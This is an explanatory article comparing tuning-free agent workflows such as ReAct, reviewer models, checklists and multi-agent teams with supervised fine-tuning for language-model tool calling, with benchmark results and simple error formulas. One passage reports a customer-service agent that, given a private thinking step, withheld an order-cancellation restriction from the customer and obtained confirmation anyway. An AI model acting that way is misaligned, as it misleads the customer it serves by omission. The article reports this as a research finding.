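# Agent workflows without training versus supervised fine-tuning for tool use in language models: which generalises better

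## How a language model calls tools, and two ways to improve it

A large language model only produces text, so it cannot look up this morning's gold price or issue a refund by itself. Tool use is the standard way around this limit. Developers give the model a list of outside programs, and the model writes a request for one of them in a format that ordinary software can read and execute. Coding agents and customer-service bots work this way. Models still get some of these requests wrong, and researchers have two main ways of reducing the errors. They can leave the model unchanged and add steps around it while it runs, or they can train it further on examples of correct requests. Either approach can raise scores on the tools and tests its developers had in mind, but it is harder to determine how well each works on other tools and tests.

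### A tool call, step by step

Suppose a user asks what an ounce of gold costs in US dollars. (This simplifies an example that the survey *Tool Learning with Large Language Models* (Qu, Dai and colleagues, 2024) works through with OpenAI's GPT-4.) The model receives the question and a *schema* for each of its two available tools. A schema is a machine-readable description of a tool's name, purpose, and parameters, including their types.

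```
metal_price         Current price of a precious metal, in US dollars
  metal             string, required    XAU (gold) or XAG (silver)
  unit              string, optional    "ounce" or "gram"; default "ounce"
```

convert_currency    Converts an amount between national currencies
  amount            number, required
  from              string, required    three-letter currency code
  to                string, required    three-letter currency code
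```

Real schemas usually hold the same information in JSON, a text format for structured data. The correct *tool call* is `metal_price(metal="XAU")`. The tool returns `{"price_usd": 1919.76}`, and the model answers that an ounce of gold costs $1,919.76.

According to Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a language model uses a tool by writing a structured call. The developer's code or a server at Anthropic, not the model, runs the operation and adds the result to the conversation. OpenAI's *function calling* guide describes the same exchange as two requests to the model. The first contains the question and the tool definitions. The second adds the call and its output, which the model uses to write its reply.

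Many tasks need several calls. To work out what five ounces of gold are worth in Chinese yuan, the model has to get the price before it can write `convert_currency(amount=9598.80, from="USD", to="CNY")`. A short program sends the conversation to the model, executes any call in the reply, appends the result and sends everything again, until the model replies without a call. That reply counts as the final answer. This process is the *agent loop*, and the full record of one task, with its reasoning, calls and results, is a *trajectory*. In *Basics of LLM Tool Use and The Road to Today’s Agents*, Lambert calls all the software around the model the "harness" and points out that a benchmark score always reflects both the model and the harness.

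Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Evolution of Tool Use in LLM Agents*, put the loop into symbols. Slightly rearranged, each step is

aₜ ~ π(· | hₜ, mₜ; θ)

Here π is the model and θ is its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The history hₜ contains the request and all earlier calls and results, and mₜ is any notes or memory the system keeps. The action aₜ is either a call, which consists of a tool and its arguments, or a final answer that ends the trajectory.

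### What goes wrong

Most of the errors in the literature can occur on the gold request or a close variant of it.

| Error | Example |
|---|---|
| Wrong tool | `convert_currency(amount=1, from="XAU", to="USD")`, although the tool handles national currencies only |
| Invented tool | `gold_price()`, which appears in no schema |
| Wrong argument value | `metal_price(metal="XAG")`, which returns the price of silver |
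| Wrong argument name or type | `metal_price(symbol="XAU")`, or `amount="five"` where the schema requires a number |
| Missing argument | `metal_price()` |
| Skipped tool | The model gives a price from memory and makes no call |
| Unneeded call | The user asks for gold's chemical symbol and the model calls `metal_price` |
| Ignored result | The tool returns 1919.76 and the model answers "about $1,800" |

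Published lists classify these errors differently. ToolScan, a 2024 benchmark whose seven error types are summarised in *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), also counts redundant calls and broken formatting, but all seven types concern how the model makes calls, not what it does with the results. This omission matters because a model can get the right results and still make a mistake with them. In the survey's own example, GPT-4 had the right gold price and exchange rate, did the multiplication itself, and put five ounces at 69,495.87 yuan, about half a yuan too high.

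Errors inside the call have become rare in some recent models. *AgentEscapeBench* (2026) counted how often models left out a required parameter. At the hardest of its four levels, Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 0.3 omissions per task, GPT-5.4 averaged 1.1 and MiniMax-M2 averaged 13.4. Versions of the same model can also differ widely. At the second level, GPT-5 averaged 8.7 omissions and the newer GPT-5.4 averaged 0.7. Wrong values and wrong types persist more, and *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model* (2026) found them in most of the models it examined. It also found that accuracy depends heavily on the tool's programming language. For example, watt-tool-70B got 97.5% of single calls right with Python tools and 65% with Java tools.

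*ToolFailBench* (Soni, 2026) provides the best evidence on errors around the call. It contains 1,000 tasks in finance, medicine, law, cybersecurity and real estate. In 750 of them the model needs a tool, and the tool returns a made-up value that contradicts what a model would probably remember, as if `metal_price` returned $740. An answer with the remembered value therefore shows that the model didn't use the tool's result. The other 250 tasks need no tool. The best of 19 models, xAI's Grok-4.3, called the tool and used its result properly in 86.33% of the tasks that required one. It skipped the call in 11.8% of them and ignored the result in 1.74%. Meta's much smaller Llama-3.1-8B ignored the result in 30.43%.

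Model size only partly explains unnecessary tool calls. Llama-3.1-70B called a tool on 77.73% of the tasks that needed none, while Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B, about as large, never did. Soni attributes the difference to model family and training. If that is right, a model can learn or lose the ability to recognise when it doesn't need a tool, and any method that trains it further could affect that ability.

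### Two families of methods

The division between the two approaches comes from the survey by Qu and colleagues. They break tool use into four stages: planning the task, selecting a tool, calling it, and writing the response. For the first three stages, they sort published methods into "tuning-free" and "tuning-based".

A *tuning-free workflow* keeps the weights θ fixed and changes everything else in the formula above: what the history and memory contain, how many times the program queries the model, and what happens to a call before it runs. The survey's examples include ReAct, in which the model alternates written reasoning with calls, and EasyTool, which uses ChatGPT to make tool descriptions shorter and clearer. On the gold request, a workflow might add a second query to check whether "XAG" is the code for gold. Workflows can be used with any model, including those available only through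 a paid interface, and adding a tool requires only a schema. However, they take extra time and text at every use. Hu, Zhong and colleagues (2026) add in *Agentic Tool Use in Large Language Models* that workflows can be unreliable on complex tasks with many steps, and according to *ToolACE-DEV* (2025), they depend heavily on what the underlying model can already do.

*Supervised fine-tuning* (SFT) changes the model's weights, θ. Developers collect examples, each with a request, some schemas and the correct calls, and train the model to reproduce the calls. The trained model needs no additional steps when it runs, but developers need access to the weights, computing power and enough correct examples, which often come from a stronger model. The model may also learn the particular tools in its examples better than it learns to read a schema. Current models have usually had some tool training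 already, so experiments with SFT mostly measure how much it adds to an existing skill.

Many experiments also include a third method, reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model makes its own attempts at a task and training makes it more likely to repeat those that earn a high reward. Like SFT, RL changes the model's weights, but it needs a way to score attempts rather than a set of correct examples to copy.

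### How researchers score calls

A comparison between these methods is only as good as its scoring, and the main benchmarks score in quite different ways.

The simplest check is exact match against a reference, which suits short final answers. *GAIA* (Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues, 2023) contains 466 questions for general assistants. Many of the questions require web browsing or reading files, and each has a single short answer that a program can compare after standardising the format of numbers and strings. Humans scored 92% and GPT-4 with plugins scored 15%. By October 2025 the best score in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) was 64.8%, on the public part of the test. GAIA scoring ignores the tool calls, so a model that remembers a fact gets the same credit as one that looks it up.

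Exact match is too strict for comparing tool calls. Reordering the arguments in `convert_currency(amount=100, from="USD", to="CNY")` changes the string but not the meaning. Evaluators therefore usually parse the call into a *syntax tree*, which separates the function's name from the names and values of its arguments, and compare that with the reference. *Behavior Knowledge Merge in Reinforced Agentic Models* (2026) explains that this allows order and formatting to vary but still requires the correct types. Patil, Mao and colleagues (2025) built the standard benchmark of this kind in *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)*. It includes single and parallel calls in several programming languages, as well as cases in which the model should make no call because no available tool fits the request. Recognising those cases is called *irrelevance detection*. The comparison is deterministic,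 and *Notation Matters* (2026) counts BFCL as the most reproducible of the four benchmarks it uses. BFCL scores need a version number because the benchmark's contents have changed. According to UC Berkeley's *Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)* package page, version 3 added conversations of several turns, and version 4 added web search, memory and sensitivity to format.

A syntax-tree check examines only the call. If a task is supposed to change something, a program can instead check the *final state* of the environment, regardless of how the agent got there. For a refund task, it might check that the database lists the order as "refunded", an example from *Reinforcing Real-world Service Agents* (2026). *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) simulates customer service for a shop, an airline and a phone company. In the phone tasks, the simulated customer also has tools, such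 as a switch for airplane mode, and a function checks outcomes such as whether the customer's service is connected. Checking the final state comes closest to measuring what a user cares about, but the simulated customer is itself a language model and makes mistakes, so some failures on such a benchmark are not the agent's. Barres and colleagues found errors by the simulated customer in 16% of the phone conversations (6% critical) and in 40% of conversations in the retail tasks of the earlier τ-bench (12% critical). A state check also can't grade the gold question, which changes nothing in any database. For conversations of several turns, BFCL therefore combines a state check with a comparison of the model's execution path against a minimal correct one, as *LoopTool* (2025) describes.

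The remaining option is a *judge model*, a second language model that reads the trajectory and grades it. *ToolLLM* (Qin, Liang and colleagues, 2023) uses ChatGPT as the judge for ToolBench, a collection of 16,464 real web APIs (interfaces through which one program requests data or actions from another) with instructions for training and testing. A fixed reference answer wouldn't work there because the APIs change over time and any request has countless valid solutions. ChatGPT judged whether a model completed the instruction (the pass rate) and which of two solutions was better (the win rate). It agreed with human annotators 87.1% of the time on pass rate and 80.3% on win rate. Because it differs from people on about one comparison in five, its judgments are weak evidence for ranking two methods that are only a few points apart.

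Soni's data show that the choice of scorer can change which model ranks higher. He graded every trajectory with a fixed set of rules and again by majority vote among the rules and two judge models. Qwen3.5-9B used tools properly more often than Claude Haiku 4.5 under the rules alone (70.4% against 68.93%), but less often under the majority vote (70.03% against 76.47%). The rules miss some faithful paraphrases, and some models paraphrase more than others. Fine-tuning can change a model's phrasing as well as its competence, so the choice of scorer can also mislead comparisons between tuned and untuned models.

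### The open question

Qu and colleagues wrote in a 2024 survey that tuning-based methods can give better results but "perform poorly with new tools not included in the dataset", while tuning-free methods are more flexible. But Qin and colleagues had reported in 2023 that their fine-tuned model, ToolLLaMA, could use APIs absent from its training data when it had the documentation, and that on another team's dataset it did about as well as a system made for that dataset. *Enhancing Tool Learning in Large Language Models with Hierarchical Error Checklists* (2025) also says that tuning-based methods perform better, but its comparison doesn't include the warning about new tools.

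These statements are compatible if fine-tuning does better on familiar tools and worse on unfamiliar ones, or if it does better on both but by a smaller margin on unfamiliar ones. Anyone whose tools change from month to month should choose differently in these two cases. Only experiments can show which case holds, by comparing the two families on tools and benchmarks they were not built for.

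## Reasoning about a call and checking it before it runs

The simplest tuning-free workflows use a single model and change what it reads or writes before or after each call. Some add information that the first attempt lacked, such as the result of a real call or the fact that an attempt failed. Others only have the model review the same information again.

### Five single-agent workflows

*Chain-of-thought* prompting asks a model to write out its reasoning before it commits to an answer. For tool use, this splits each step of the agent loop in two. The model writes some reasoning rₜ, and then a call that can depend on it:

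rₜ ~ π(· | hₜ; θ), then aₜ ~ π(· | hₜ, rₜ; θ)

For the gold request, the model might write "Gold is XAU, and the price is per ounce by default" and then `metal_price(metal="XAU")`. Both facts were already in the schema, so the reasoning adds no new information. It can still help, because it puts the relevant facts side by side before the model fills in the arguments. But a mistake in the reasoning can carry over into the call.

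*ReAct* repeats this inside the loop, where the model writes a thought, makes a call, reads the result and writes the next thought. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026), a technical report on the Chinese lab MiniMax's models, writes this trajectory as (r₁, a₁, o₁, r₂, a₂, o₂, …), where r is a thought, a is a call and o is a tool's result. In the five-ounce example, the second thought can use the price the first call returned, which a plan written entirely in advance couldn't contain. Hu and colleagues treat this alternation as the standard loop for prompting-based tool use.

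Developers still have to decide whether the model sees its earlier thoughts at later steps or only the calls and results. Keeping the thoughts seems to help. Liu, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training*, found that keeping them added about 3 to 5% on BFCL's multi-turn tasks for two small Qwen3 models. The effect is modest, since changing only the random seed moved multi-turn scores by up to about 3%. *DeepTool* (2026) reports gains on all seven of its benchmarks for a model trained to think between calls. MiniMax says keeping earlier thoughts helps because the model otherwise has to work out its constraints and partial conclusions again at every turn.

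ReAct follows a single path, so one bad call early on can spoil everything after it. *ToolLLM*, by Qin and colleagues, addresses this with *DFSDT*, a depth-first search over a tree of calls. Each node is the state after one call and its result. The model extends the current branch until it either gives a final answer or calls a special function to give up. If it gives up, the program returns to an earlier node, shows the model what it has already tried from there and asks for something different. For example, if `convert_currency(amount=1, from="XAU", to="USD")` returns an error, the model can abandon that branch and try `metal_price` from the start. If the first branch succeeds, DFSDT takes no more steps than ReAct. Returning to an earlier node doesn't reverse the effects of calls already made, which is harmless for a price lookup but not for a refund.

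*Self-Refine* (Madaan et al., 2023) has the model draft an answer, criticise it in free text and revise it, several times if necessary. The same model does all three steps and no tool runs between them, so the critique contains no facts that were unavailable for the draft. In *Reflexion* (Shinn et al., 2023), the model finishes an attempt, receives a signal of success or failure, writes a short diagnosis, stores it in memory (the mₜ in the formula for the agent loop) and tries again. The signal adds evidence about what went wrong, but the method needs a way to recognise failure and a task that the agent can safely repeat.

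| Workflow | What the next attempt has that the first lacked | Do tools have to run first? |
|---|---|---|
| Chain-of-thought | The model's own reasoning | No |
| ReAct | Results of earlier calls | Yes |
| DFSDT | Results and errors from abandoned branches | Yes |
| Self-Refine | The model's own critique | No |
| Reflexion | The outcome of a whole attempt, with a diagnosis | Yes |

### When written reasoning helps and when it harms

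Many current models have a "thinking" mode that produces reasoning before each reply, so developers can often switch chain-of-thought on or off. Whether it improves tool calls depends on the model, the length of the reasoning and the task.

Qi (2026), in *Brief Is Better*, measured the effect of reasoning length on 200 BFCL tasks, each with two to four candidate functions. The program let the model reason for a fixed number of tokens (words or pieces of words), then cut it off and asked for the call. The table gives the percentage of correct calls.

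| Reasoning tokens | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen2.5-7B | Phi-3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 44.0 | 40.5 | 29.5 |
| 32 | 64.0 | 82.5 | 86.0 |
| 64 | 58.0 | 78.5 | 83.5 |
| 128 | 51.5 | 36.0 | 74.5 |
| 256 | 25.0 | 18.0 | 66.5 |
| 512 | 22.5 | 14.0 | 57.5 |

In the smallest model, brief reasoning mainly improved the choice of function. The share of tasks with a wrong choice fell from 30.5% to 1.5% with 32 tokens of reasoning. With 256 tokens, it rose back to 28.0%, and the model invented a function in another 18.0% of tasks. On one task, it called `photosynthesis.process` when the three functions available were all for weather.

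These are small, older models without special training in long reasoning, and the two Qwen models wrote until the cut-off at every length. They may have kept writing after reaching an answer. The scores without reasoning are also surprisingly low, given that Liu and colleagues measured 88.5% for Qwen3-4B, a newer model, on BFCL's synthetic single-turn tasks. Part of the jump at 32 tokens may come from making up for an unhelpful prompt. The experiment is good evidence that more reasoning isn't always better, but the best length for a December 2026 model could be very different.

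Thinking helps most newer models, though often only slightly. *CCTU* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine of them on 200 tasks with an average of seven types of constraint per task, such as a limit on the number of calls or a required order. Its strict score counts only tasks that a model solves without breaking any constraint. Thinking raised this score for seven models, most for ByteDance's Seed-2.0-Pro (from 10.00% to 14.83%). It lowered the score of Kimi K2.5 from 10.67% to 7.67% and that of Claude Opus 4.6 from 15.50% to 14.83%, a difference smaller than the variation between runs. Ye and colleagues attribute both drops to overthinking, with the models sometimes rewriting argument values specified in the prompt.

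The gains can be much larger when the model has to combine a request with other information. On the simple tasks of *SMH-Bench* (2026), a smart-home benchmark, DeepSeek-V3.2 did better with thinking in all seven categories of one evaluation setting. The gain ranged from 2 points for questions about the state of the home to 26 points for requests that depended on remembered user preferences. By contrast, *Enhancing Tool Learning in Large Language Models with Hierarchical Error Checklists* used datasets in which most requests need a single tool. A step-by-step prompt lowered GPT-4 Turbo's average score for tool names and parameters from 77.86 to 75.62 and Llama-3.1-8B's from 64.67 to 60.08, but raised Llama-3-8B's from 48.29 to 52.03.

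Reasoning looks riskier when the right decision is to make no call. In *The Reasoning Trap*, Yin, Sha and colleagues (2025) wrote requests for 296 tools and withheld the tool each request needed. When they offered an irrelevant tool instead, Qwen3-8B misused it or invented another in 36.2% of cases with thinking off and 56.8% with thinking on. The rise was smaller for Qwen3-32B, from 46.6% to 50.7%. The researchers also used RL to train two versions of Qwen2.5-7B with the same data and reward. With no tools available, the rate of invented calls was 34.8% before training, 41.4% after training on calls alone, and 90.2% after training to reason before each call. The reasoning version also learned its training task better, so more effective training, rather than reasoning itself, may explain some of the gap.

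Customer service brings a different problem, because the customer can't see the agent's reasoning. In *Thinking Is Not Telling*, Li, Oh and colleagues (2026) had five models, from GPT-4o to GPT-5, write a private thought before every step, and the success rate fell in 10 of 15 combinations of model and domain. GPT-4.1 dropped from 73.33% to 65.51% on retail tasks, although it rose from 44.00% to 52.00% on airline tasks. In one conversation, a customer wanted to cancel a garden hose, but the system could only cancel the whole order. The agent without the thinking step explained this, and the customer kept the order. The agent with the thinking step noted the details of the request privately, didn't tell the customer about the restriction and got the customer to confirm the cancellation. A prompt reminding agents to disclose such information reduced the damage.

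A model used without fine-tuning has no single score to compare with a fine-tuned model's, because it can do better or worse depending on whether thinking is on. Thinking may also raise accuracy on requests that need a tool while lowering irrelevance detection, or the reverse.

### A reviewer that reads the call first

Workflows that learn from results all have to run a tool first. If an agent has deleted an alarm that it should have updated, a good diagnosis afterwards doesn't restore the alarm. *Reinforced Agent* (Ta, Zhu and Shayandeh, 2026), from Apple, puts the check before execution. The agent, GPT-4o throughout, proposes a call, and a reviewer model checks it against the conversation and the tool documentation. If the reviewer finds an error, the program adds its comments to the conversation and GPT-4o tries again, up to a fixed number of rounds. In the paper's example, GPT-4o proposes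 a call for New York's weather in Celsius, the reviewer comments that US cities should default to Fahrenheit, and the second call passes.

On BFCL's curated single-turn tasks, the best reviewer was GPT-5 mini with an automatically optimised prompt and at most two rounds. It raised irrelevance detection from 84.9% to 90.4%, but raised the average on requests that need a tool only from 90.9% to 92.5%. On BFCL's tasks from real users, it raised irrelevance detection from 77.6% to 83.6%, but the average on requests that need a tool fell from 79.2% to 78.5%. A reviewer that stops unneeded calls may also stop or alter some that the user wanted.

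Ta and colleagues also tried having GPT-4o write five candidate calls and letting the reviewer pick the best. Irrelevance detection barely changed, staying between 85.4% and 85.8%. If every candidate contains a call when the right answer is to make none, the reviewer has no correct option to pick, but it could still tell the agent in a written comment that no call is needed.

The first reviewer, GPT-4o with a short general prompt, kept rejecting good calls as "incomplete" because they came without results, although no results could exist before the call ran. This led to unnecessary rounds in 23% of cases. An explicit instruction that a call on its own is a complete response reduced the figure to 8%.

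On τ²-Bench, that short general prompt did best. With GPT-4o as the reviewer and up to five rounds, it raised the average success rate from 48.7% to 55.8%:

| Domain | GPT-4o alone | With reviewer | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 42.0% | 40.7% | −1.3 |
| Retail | 62.9% | 62.6% | −0.3 |
| Telecom | 41.2% | 64.0% | +22.8 |
| Average | 48.7% | 55.8% | +7.1 |

The whole gain came from telecom, and performance fell slightly in the other two domains. Violations of the company's policy made up 31% of failures without the reviewer and 18% with it, so the reviewer seems to have caught many of them. The share of failures in which the agent talked too much rose from 10% to 27%.

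Reviewer prompts tuned for BFCL introduced errors on τ²-Bench, where an agent has to follow a policy and keep a customer informed over dozens of turns. Even a prompt rewritten for τ²-Bench averaged 52.9%, less than the short general one. The optimised BFCL prompt includes instructions to treat thresholds as inclusive and to prefer 0.03 over 3 for three percent, unless a tool's documentation specifies otherwise. These conventions may match BFCL's reference answers, but another company's tools could easily use different ones. So a workflow can overfit to a benchmark without any change to the model's weights.

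The check is also slow. With GPT-4o as the reviewer and up to five rounds, the average BFCL task took 6.2 times as long, 7.87 seconds instead of 1.27. A τ²-Bench conversation took 2.4 times as long, 384.3 seconds instead of 158.7. These times were not measured with the GPT-5 mini reviewer that reached 90.4%, which had a much longer prompt and fewer rounds.

### When a reviewer pays

A reviewer can fix wrong calls and spoil right ones, and the balance depends on how many of each the agent makes. Let p be the agent's accuracy without a reviewer, h the share of its errors that the review fixes, and k the share of its correct calls that the review breaks. After the review, the correct calls are the ones that were right and survived plus the ones that were wrong and got fixed:

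p′ = p(1 − k) + (1 − p)h

Subtracting p gives the net change:

Δ = (1 − p)h − pk

The reviewer helps when Δ is positive, which means h/k is greater than p/(1 − p). For an agent that is right half the time, h only has to exceed k. At 90% accuracy h has to be more than nine times k, and at 95% more than nineteen times. The same reviewer can therefore help an older model and make a newer, more accurate one worse.

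The formula works for any step that revises an answer, and Qi's experiment provides a check. Without reasoning, the 1.5B model got 88 tasks right and 112 wrong. With 32 tokens of reasoning, it corrected 60 of the 112 wrong answers, so h is 54%, and got 20 of the 88 right ones wrong, so k is 23%. The formula gives a gain of 0.56 × 0.54 − 0.44 × 0.23 = 0.20, which matches the rise from 44% to 64%.

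Ta and colleagues' own figures don't pass this check. They report 36.8% "helpfulness" and 11.7% "harmfulness" for o3-mini as the reviewer on BFCL's curated tasks, and describe these as the share of GPT-4o's errors that the reviewer corrected and the share of its correct responses that it spoiled. At p = 0.9 this would mean

Δ = 0.1 × 0.368 − 0.9 × 0.117 = −0.069

or a loss of about 7 points. Yet accuracy with this reviewer rose, to 91.8% on requests that need a tool and 91.0% on irrelevance detection. In another passage, the paper defines both figures as shares of all test cases. That can't be right either, because GPT-4o was wrong on only about a tenth of the cases and the reviewer couldn't have fixed 36.8% of them.

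The numbers would fit if they were shares of the cases in which the reviewer asked for a change. It would then have intervened in roughly 4% of the requests that need a tool and 24% of the irrelevance cases. This is a guess, since the paper gives no such definition, so the 3:1 ratio of benefit to risk that Ta and colleagues highlight is hard to use. The accuracy figures are also inconsistent. With GPT-4o as the reviewer and the manually tuned BFCL prompt, accuracy on irrelevance detection is 90.4% in one experiment but 84.6% in the full results, slightly below the agent alone. That gap is larger than the headline gain of 5.5 points, from 84.9% to 90.4% with GPT-5 mini. The gain is a before-and-after comparison and doesn't depend on the 3:1 ratio, but a replication would make it more convincing.

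Long tasks make k more important. The τ²-Bench conversations in this study had about 40 turns. A reviewer that spoiled one correct turn in a hundred would introduce an error into about a third of otherwise faultless conversations (1 − 0.99⁴⁰ ≈ 0.33), although the agent could recover from some of these mistakes.

Whether a reviewer is worth having also depends on how much harm a wrong call does. Suppose the reviewer can only block a call and ask a human to look at it. If executing a wrong call is c times as harmful as delaying a right one, the condition becomes c(1 − p)h > pk, where h and k are now the shares of wrong and right calls that the reviewer blocks. When c is large enough, as it may be for deleting a database, a reviewer can be worth having even if 95% of calls are already right and it raises many false alarms.

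The value of h depends on whether the reviewer spots the error and whether the agent can repair it, so a better reviewer would do little for an agent that can't use the feedback. In CCTU, programs check every constraint and give the model detailed feedback on which one it broke, yet the share of violations that models then corrected ranged from 18.57% for OpenAI's o3 to 65.36% for Claude Opus 4.6.

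### Checking against explicit criteria

Some checks can bring k close to zero. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) uses ordinary software to check an agent's commands before they run. For the search command `grep`, it confirms that the program exists, that the command parses, and that `grep` accepts each option. An exact check, such as whether the program exists, raises no false alarms, because a command that fails it really is wrong. False alarms come only from checks that compare a command with an incomplete or approximate reference. For the gold request, a program could reject `gold_price()` or `metal_price()` with certainty, but it would pass `metal_price(metal="XAG")`, which is a valid call for the wrong metal.

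To catch errors like that, a checker has to compare the call with the request. Free-form criticism does this unreliably, and two lines of work replace it with explicit criteria. The older is HiTEC, an error-checklist method. Its general checklist goes into the first prompt and names eight common mistakes, such as a missing parameter, a wrong type or redundant information. A model writes a second checklist for the particular tool from its documentation, with simulated requests, examples of wrong calls and advice on correcting them. The agent reads this second list after its first attempt and tries again. Both lists can be produced without running any tool.

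The checklists raised Llama-3-8B's average score for names and parameters from 48.29 to 65.52. Its score on one dataset, Nexus Raven, rose from 17.44 to 58.30. The average rose only from 64.67 to 66.42 for Llama-3.1-8B and from 77.86 to 79.12 for GPT-4 Turbo. These are 2023 and 2024 models, and the weakest one gained the most by far. A list of common mistakes probably helps a model less if it rarely makes them.

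LeVine, Evers and colleagues (2026), in *RubricRefine*, generate the criteria anew for each task. Their agents write a short program that calls several tools, and the program may run only once. Before it does, a model reads the request and the tool documentation and writes a *rubric*, a list of checks for this task. The checks cover four things:

- whether the program uses the right tools
- whether each call matches the tool's documented signature
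- whether every value comes from the request or an earlier result
- whether the final output has the required form

The same model then marks each item as passed or failed, gives an overall score from 1 to 10 and suggests repairs. The agent revises its program until it scores 10, for up to five rounds, and the best version then runs.

Many of the errors these methods target produce no error message. If a program calls `convert_currency(amount=9598.80, from="CNY", to="USD")` when the user wanted to convert dollars to yuan, the tool still returns an ordinary number. LeVine and colleagues compared several ways of catching such mistakes on M3ToolEval, a benchmark of tasks with several tools. The table shows average success over seven models, from GPT-4o to Claude Sonnet 4.6.

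| Method | Basis for revising the program | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Single attempt | None | 0.62 |
| Self-Refine | Free-form critique by the same model | 0.64 |
| Self-Debug | Output and errors from real runs | 0.74 |
| Fixed rubric | General criteria | 0.78 |
| RubricRefine | Criteria written for the task | 0.86 |

Self-Refine produced a small average gain, but only the two open-weight models improved, and the other five did worse. The fixed rubric uses the same kind of loop, so its advantage over Self-Refine comes from the structure of the feedback. Self-Debug adds information from real execution, which helps, but it revises only when something visibly fails. The result doesn't seem to depend on a model approving its own work. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 checked GPT-4.1's programs, success was 0.861, compared with 0.852 when GPT-4.1 checked them itself.

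The gain of 24 points is much larger than anything Ta and colleagues found on BFCL, and the formula explains part of the difference. The agents here started between 0.46 and 0.74, so there were more errors to fix and fewer correct programs to spoil. The tasks also involve passing values from one tool to another, where the rubric has most to check. On API-Bank, where most tasks need a single call, RubricRefine made no clear difference for the four OpenAI models. On AppWorld, where agents act repeatedly in simulated apps, it did better than unchecked agents from the third turn on and was still ahead by the eighth, though by less. RubricRefine's extra work also made it slower, at 30.0 seconds per task with GPT-4.1 compared with 3.1 for Self-Debug.

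Other recent designs give the checker more information than the text of the call. *Prefix Executability* (2026) applies a checklist to the agent's whole plan before the first call. The checklist rejects, for example, a step that uses a value no earlier step has produced. The checker in *Action Verification through Conjecture and Refutation for Language Model Agents* (2026) can run read-only code to inspect the live environment, so it could look up whether an order has already shipped before approving a cancellation. *SWE-VERIFIER* (2026) compares checkers for coding agents that receive only a proposed action with checkers that also receive the output it would produce. Where a harmless trial run is possible, that output provides some of the information a checker normally lacks before execution.

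Criteria taken from documentation need no training examples, so a developer can apply them to a new tool as soon as its schema exists. But their quality depends on that schema. LeVine and colleagues tested this with GPT-4o by damaging the documentation. When they cut the last quarter, half or three quarters of each tool description, the success rate fell sharply with and without RubricRefine, but stayed about 0.2 higher with it. When they replaced every documented parameter name with a meaningless one such as `arg0`, a single attempt succeeded 60.0% of the time, compared with 42.1% for RubricRefine. The rubric required the wrong names, so the agent rewrote correct calls to use them.

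## Dividing the work among several agents

A *multi-agent workflow* splits a task among two or more agents that send one another messages. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes it from a single agent by the number of loops that control the work. An agent that reasons, calls tools and criticises its own drafts is still one agent, because it does all of this in one loop with one history. By this definition, Self-Refine is a single-agent workflow, while GPT-4o with a separate reviewer is a two-agent workflow.

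In most teams, every agent runs on the same model, and only the text it reads is different. In the notation of the agent loop, agent i's next step is

aₜⁱ ~ π(· | pⁱ, hₜⁱ; θ)

where pⁱ is the agent's own instructions, including the schemas of its tools, and hₜⁱ is its own history. The weights θ carry no superscript because the agents share them. One agent learns what another has found only through a message.

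### What passes between the agents

Kim and colleagues compare four arrangements, which differ in who may send messages to whom. The last column gives the average number of model turns per task in their experiments. A single agent needed 7.2.

| Arrangement | Messages | Final answer | Turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | None between workers; each sends its output to an aggregator | The aggregator joins the outputs without comparing them | 11.4 |
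| Centralised | An orchestrator sends out subtasks and workers return findings, for several rounds | The orchestrator checks and combines the findings | 27.7 |
| Decentralised | Every agent can write to every other in rounds of debate | The agents reach a consensus | 26.1 |
| Hybrid | As in a centralised team, plus some messages between workers | The orchestrator combines the findings | 44.3 |

Suppose a user wants the prices of gold and silver in yuan. In a centralised team, the orchestrator could give gold to one worker and silver to another. Each worker calls `metal_price` and then `convert_currency`, and reports a single number. The orchestrator can't tell whether the two workers used different exchange rates unless they report those too.

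Commercial products already use such teams. *Claude Code Swarms* (2026) describes a team mode in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in which a lead agent delegates to teammates that work in parallel and coordinate with each other. This design is a hybrid in the table's terms.

### Reasons for and against a team

Agents in a team can specialise. A worker that only converts currencies needs one schema and short instructions, so it has fewer tools to confuse. Several workers can also search different sources at the same time, and an agent may notice a mistake more easily if another agent made it. Kim and colleagues report logical contradiction rates of 12.3 to 18.7% for a single agent and 9.1% for centralised teams.

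On the other side, every division adds a piece that can fail. Guo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Pay for the Fault, Not the Flow*, model this by treating subtasks as independent. If subtask i succeeds with probability qᵢ, the whole workflow succeeds with probability

P = q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ

A team of four agents outperforms a single agent that completes a task 60% of the time only if the team's subtasks succeed more than about 88% of the time on average, since 0.88⁴ ≈ 0.60. Narrower subtasks are easier, so the team may well reach that rate, but this isn't guaranteed. The time saved is also limited, because a team takes as long as its longest chain of dependent subtasks. In some tasks every subtask depends on the one before it, so running agents in parallel saves no time.

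Critics of teams also argue that messages lose context, agents have to share a budget, and errors spread from one agent to the next. Kim and colleagues' measurements give these arguments mixed support. Agents in centralised teams forgot established facts in 8.3% of cases, compared with 15.8 to 25.2% for a single agent, even though an orchestrator has to compress what it knows into a message. The orchestrator apparently reduces forgetting by gathering the findings in one place. Coordination failures, such as misread messages and conflicting assignments, occurred at a rate of 12.4% in hybrid teams, compared with 1.8% in centralised teams.

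The experiments allowed about 4,800 reasoning tokens per task on average. That gives a single agent about 670 tokens for each of its 7.2 turns, but a hybrid team only about 110 for each of its 44.3. It isn't clear how strictly the limit was enforced, because the paper also reports that teams used 1.6 to 6.2 times as many tokens as a single agent.

Kim and colleagues report that independent teams amplify errors 17.2 times and centralised teams 4.4 times. These factors estimate, from token records, how much extra work coordination failures cause, not how many more tasks fail. Independent teams failed on 63.0% of tasks and single agents on 53.4%, a ratio of 1.18. Error amplification had no significant effect on success once the researchers accounted for their other measures of coordination.

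### Where teams gained and where they lost

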